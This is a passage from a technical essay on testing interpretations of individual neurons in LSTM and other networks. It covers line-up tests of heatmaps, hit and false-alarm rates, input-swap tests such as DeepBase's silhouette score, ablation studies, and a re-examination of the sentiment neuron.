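With five viewers, the probability of at least two correct choices by chance would be 2.3%, and of at least three, about 0.1%. The formula assumes that the viewers choose independently. If all five see the same 20 heatmaps and one happens to look odd, they will tend to agree on it, even if training did not cause the oddity. Giving each viewer a new set of untrained cells would reduce this problem, but the viewers would all still see the same trained cell.

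In 2010, *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues) introduced the method to visualisation researchers as a protection against seeing patterns in random noise. It also presented the "Rorschach", a procedure from the 2009 paper in which the viewer looks at a series of plots without real patterns and describes any that seem to have one. This measures the viewer's false-alarm rate. Buja and colleagues advise leaving the viewer unsure whether the real plot is in the series, because people who know that every plot is noise become less attentive. For recurrent networks, the mismatched heatmaps suggested earlier would serve the same purpose.

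The line-up could also test the lists that LSTMVis produces. A researcher could select the same noun phrase in a trained network and in 19 untrained ones, print the top five matches from each, and ask which list's passages have the most in common with each other. Using only the top five would leave 100 passages to read instead of the thousand in the full lists.

A viewer can pick the trained cell for a reason unrelated to its label. Training often gives a cell a longer memory, so the trained heatmap might stand out because its colours change slowly. Asking viewers what they noticed would help. The researcher could also use 19 mismatched heatmaps of the same trained cell as decoys and ask which of the 20 best follows the quotations. Every heatmap would then change colour at about the same rate, so viewers would have to check where the changes fall in the text. A researcher could also score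 numerically how well each heatmap follows the quotations and compare the scores with viewers' choices, much as Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) compared line-ups with conventional tests in linear regression in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*.

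## Does a chosen cell do what its label says?

After picking a cell and giving it a label, a researcher can test the label in three main ways. Scoring the cell on new text shows how often its activity agrees with the label. Altering the text shows which of several rival labels the activity follows. Ablation shows whether the network's predictions depend on the cell. Each test gives stronger support than the one before it for the claim that the network uses the cell to track the labelled property. A cell can score well on new text but fail on altered text, and it can pass both tests without affecting any prediction.

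### Hits and false alarms on new text

Scoring a cell against its label requires both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, because a cell that is always on would have a perfect hit rate. The hit rate is how often the cell is on when a character has the property, and the remaining cases are misses. The false-alarm rate is how often the cell is on when a character lacks the property.

A unit's heatmap can look clean even when the unit predicts its label only modestly well. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 15 LSTM networks to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish. In each network, they looked for the unit that best predicted whether a word was inside brackets or quotation marks. Their heatmap of one such unit, from an English–Spanish network, is red inside the brackets and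 blue outside. The best units in the three English–Spanish networks had F1 scores of 57, 59 and 72. Across all 15 networks, the scores ranged from 37 to 76, with a median of 60.

An F1 of about 70 doesn't necessarily mean a unit is poor. Suppose 5% of words are inside brackets, and a unit is on for 90% of them and for 3% of all other words. Its F1 would be 73, because about 39% of the words it marks would be false alarms, given how common words outside brackets are. A 40-word heatmap would typically contain about one stray coloured word, which a viewer could easily overlook. A unit that is on for 73% of words inside brackets and 1.4% of other words would have the same F1, so it is better to publish both rates.

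### Altering the input to separate rival labels

A label can score well on ordinary text and still be wrong. One unit that Bau and colleagues found was mostly positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, but it might have been responding to the endings *-s* and *-ed* instead of to tense. Ordinary text contains a few words that can separate these explanations, and the results on them were mixed. The unit was negative on *held*, which is past tense without *-ed*, and this supports the tense label. But it was weakly positive on the nouns *videos* and *punishments*, which suggests that it responded to the ending *-s*.

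Instead of waiting for such words to turn up, a researcher can create them. DeepBase, the program by Sellam and colleagues, does so with swaps like the earlier ones of *or* and *chicken* for *and*. The test keeps the start of a text fixed and changes only the last symbol, $s$. A baseline swap, $s^b$, leaves the label's value as it was, and a treatment swap, $s^t$, changes it. If $a$ is the activity of the chosen units at that symbol, the two changes in activity are

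$$\Delta^b = a(s^b) - a(s), \qquad \Delta^t = a(s^t) - a(s)$$

The null hypothesis is that both kinds of change come from the same distribution. DeepBase uses the silhouette score to measure how well the two kinds separate. For each change, let *A* be its average distance from the other changes of the same kind and *B* its average distance from those of the other kind. The score is (*B* − *A*) divided by the larger of *A* and *B*, averaged over all changes. If two baseline swaps changed a unit by 0.0 and 0.2, and two treatment swaps changed it by 0.8 and 1.0, the score would be about 0.75. When the two kinds overlap completely, the score is close to zero or below it.

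In the 16-unit bracket network mentioned earlier, Sellam and colleagues partly knew the answer, because they had pushed some of the units to follow a chosen label. They had done this by minimising a weighted average of two losses:

$$w \times \text{loss on the label} + (1-w) \times \text{loss on the next character}$$

with *w* normally set to 0.5. They then used a classifier with an L1 penalty to pick out the units that best predicted the label, and compared these with the same number of random units.

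For the label "this character is a bracket", the baseline swap exchanged an opening bracket for a closing one or the reverse, and the treatment swap replaced a bracket with a digit. The chosen units passed the test, as their changes fell into two clear groups while those of the random units overlapped. The chosen units also had higher silhouette scores at every value of *w* that the researchers tried. This label is easy, though, because it depends only on the current character and requires no memory.

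The units for "nesting level is 4" failed the test. Each digit in the text gives its own nesting depth, as in `0(1(2((44))))`, so a unit could track the depth or only recognise the character 4. The baseline swap replaced a 4 with another digit, which leaves the depth unchanged, and the treatment swap replaced it with an opening bracket. The table shows what each kind of unit should do after the text `0(1(2((`.

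| Next character | Depth | Unit that follows depth 4 | Unit that follows the digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (original) | 4 | On | On |
| 2 (baseline swap) | 4 | On | Off |
| ( (treatment swap) | 5 | Off | Off |

A unit that follows depth should change only after the treatment swap, while one that follows the digit should change equally after both swaps. The changes after the two swaps were indistinguishable, so Sellam and colleagues suspected that these units followed the digit.

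This would have been hard to see in a heatmap. In `0(1(2((44))))`, a unit for depth 4 would be on at the fourth opening bracket and both 4s, while a unit for the digit 4 would be on only at the 4s. The two heatmaps would differ at one character out of 13, and a viewer could easily mistake the digit unit for a depth unit that switches on one step late. Colouring more strings wouldn't help much, because the digit 4 appears only at depth 4. The test separates the two labels by using strings that the language doesn't allow, such as one with a 2 at depth 4.

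The network never saw such strings in training, so even a real depth unit might behave oddly on them. Units that reacted to neither swap would also give indistinguishable results. The sizes of the changes would show whether this happened, since a digit unit should react strongly to both swaps, but Sellam and colleagues don't give them.

They also tried the label "current nesting level", and none of the chosen units did better than random ones. They say this label is nearly the same as the network's own task. If so, most of the 16 units may carry some information about nesting level, which would make random units a poor comparison.

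A better test of a quotation cell than changing the current character would be to delete the opening quotation mark and leave the next 50 characters alone, because the label depends on a mark that may be far back in the text. If the cell tracks whether the text is inside a quotation, it should now be off at the 50th character, but if it responds only to recent characters, it should be unaffected. As a baseline, the researcher could delete an ordinary letter from the same part of the text.

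### Removing the cell

Ablation tests whether the network uses the cell, and the result depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose that closing quotation marks make up 0.5% of the characters in *War and Peace*, and that removing a cell cuts the probability the network gives each of them to a third of its former value. The loss on those characters would rise by 1.1, but the average loss over all characters would rise by only about 0.006, from 1.082 to 1.088. Karpathy and colleagues put the sampling error of their average losses at up to 0.004, so the damage would be easy to miss in the average, though obvious in the loss on closing quotation marks alone.

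Spare copies of a cell can also hide its role. The hand-built quotation cell multiplies the odds of a quotation mark by about ten. If the network instead had two identical cells, each with half the output weight, its predictions would be the same. Removing one would still leave the odds multiplied by about three.

The damage also depends on the value that replaces the cell's activity. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units of an image classifier at their average activity did more damage than holding them at zero. In the hand-built cell, zero means "outside a quotation". If a trained cell is near −1 outside quotations and near +1 inside, it would rarely be at zero, so some of the damage from setting it to zero might come from the unusual value.

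A more informative intervention sets the unit to the value it would have if the property were different. Bau and colleagues did this with the unit that best predicted tense in an English–Spanish translation network. Changing its value switched the translation of past-tense verbs to the present in 67% of cases, and of present-tense verbs to the past in 49%. In many of the other cases, the translated word had no tense. Number and gender were harder to control, with success rates of 37% and 21% even when they changed five units. The tense result is good evidence for the label because the translations changed in the direction the label predicts.

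### The sentiment neuron after removal

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ran the best-known test of a published unit in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They re-examined the sentiment neuron, which classified film reviews almost as well as its whole network of 4,096 units. They trained classifiers on the final values of all the units, of all the units except the sentiment neuron, and of the sentiment neuron alone. The table shows the accuracy of each, in percent, on four sets of reviews.

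| Values given to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford sentences. These results refute Radford and colleagues' claim that one unit holds nearly all of the network's information about sentiment.

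But the sentiment neuron alone was still right on 84.5% to 91.5% of reviews, so the result doesn't refute its label. The success of 100 random units doesn't refute it either, because weak signals can be accurate when combined. If 100 independent units were each right 55% of the time, together they would be right about 88.5% of the time, which is the sentiment neuron's accuracy on the Stanford sentences.

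Donnelly and Roegiest's result also doesn't show that the network could work without the neuron, because they removed its value only from the classifier's inputs, not from the running network. While the network processed each review, the neuron could still influence every other unit through the gates, so some of the information in those units may have come from it. Testing this would require holding the neuron at a fixed value throughout each review and then training the classifier. Radford and colleagues did fix the neuron's value in the running network in their text-generation experiment, which remains the better evidence about whether the network uses the neuron.

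Donnelly and Roegiest also added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of the reviews and tested the classifier that used the final values of all units. Its accuracy on the Stanford sentences fell from 91.8% to 52.2% with "Wonderful" and to 72.2% with "Terrible". On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one added word lowered accuracy by less than two points, but ten lowered it to 50.3% or 53.2%, depending on the word. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review was much less affected.

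The network's final state is therefore very sensitive to the last few words. The sentiment neuron's final value probably is too, but Donnelly and Roegiest didn't report this test for the neuron alone. A change in the neuron would not always be a mistake, since adding "Terrible" to the end of a short review arguably makes the review more negative. Adding the word at the beginning instead would be a useful comparison. If the neuron keeps a running balance of positive and negative words, the position should matter little, but if it mostly follows recent words, only the word at the end should have a large effect.

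### Accurate labels and important units

A label describes what makes a unit active, but the unit's importance depends on how the rest of the network uses that activity. If the hand-built quotation cell had an output weight of 0 and no other cell took its value as input, its heatmap would look the same, and removing it would not change the network's output. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, likewise found that the information encoded in a model's neurons differs from the information the model uses.

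Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, found that an LSTM with a single hidden unit can learn to recognise balanced brackets, which requires keeping count of the open ones. The network must rely on that unit for the count because nothing else in it could hold one. In a network with hundreds of cells, a cell may track the count without the network relying on it, so a researcher has to measure the cell's importance separately.

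The argument over whether selective units matter began in 2018, when Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance in image classifiers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* replied with examples such as a unit that responds to beds. Removing it lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms.

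The later paper *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that the answer also depends on when researchers remove the units. In image classifiers, selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then fell in all but the last group of layers. In the earlier layers, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, although removing random units was worse throughout. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Suppressing selectivity from the beginning made the final network worse, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if the finished network barely uses them.

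Dalvi and colleagues removed units from a recurrent translation network in the order given by two rankings. One ranked units by their weights in a classifier for parts of speech. The other used no labels and ranked units by how closely they matched a unit in a separately trained network. Removing the top 50 units in the unlabelled ranking lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 for similarity to human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by about half a point. Removing the top units in the part-of-speech ranking did less damage than removing the top units in the unlabelled ranking, but more than removing the bottom ones. The units that carried grammatical labels therefore mattered for translation, but the unlabelled ranking was better at identifying important units.

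Some of the important units had simple labels, such as the word's position in the sentence, but others had labels that few people would think to test. Bau and colleagues describe a highly ranked unit that responds to numbers only at the beginning of a sentence, apparently because such numbers introduce items in a list.

The bracket and quotation units in Bau and colleagues' networks seem to be accurate and important, but the evidence for their importance is indirect. In 13 of the 15 networks, the best such unit was among the top 50 of 500 on a similar unlabelled ranking. The two exceptions had the lowest F1 scores. In the networks where Bau and colleagues removed units, removing the top 50 did far more damage than removing the bottom 50. But they removed units in groups, so they didn't measure what any bracket unit contributes by itself.

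Two recent studies switched off neurons in non-recurrent models. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off an audio model's neurons for particular classes harmed recognition of those classes more than switching off random neurons. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total, cut its performance by 17.8%, while switching off 28 random neurons had a negligible effect. The 28 neurons were chosen because their influence differed most between questions from a commonsense test and random text, which did not require knowing what any of them responded to.

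### The published quotation cell

Karpathy and colleagues don't report running any of the three tests on their quotation cell. They give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for it, and they don't describe altering a quotation or removing the cell. Their comparison with the 20-gram model tested the whole network.

The similar units in translation networks make the label more believable, but those are different networks that read words instead of characters, and the units' scores vary widely.

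The tests would be straightforward to run on a newly trained network. Karpathy and colleagues' division of *War and Peace* leaves about 300,000 characters each for validation and testing, so a researcher could choose the cell and its threshold on one part and score it on the other. Deleting opening marks would show whether the cell's value depends on them. Adding an opening mark at a paragraph break in the middle of a speech would show whether the cell tracks being inside a quotation or having passed an odd number of quotation marks, which is what the hand-built cell computes. The researcher could also hold the cell at its usual value outside quotations while the network reads a quotation, and measure the probability the network gives to the closing mark. If that probability hardly fell, the researcher could repeat the test on all the cells that scored well on quotations together, in case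 several of them carry the same information.
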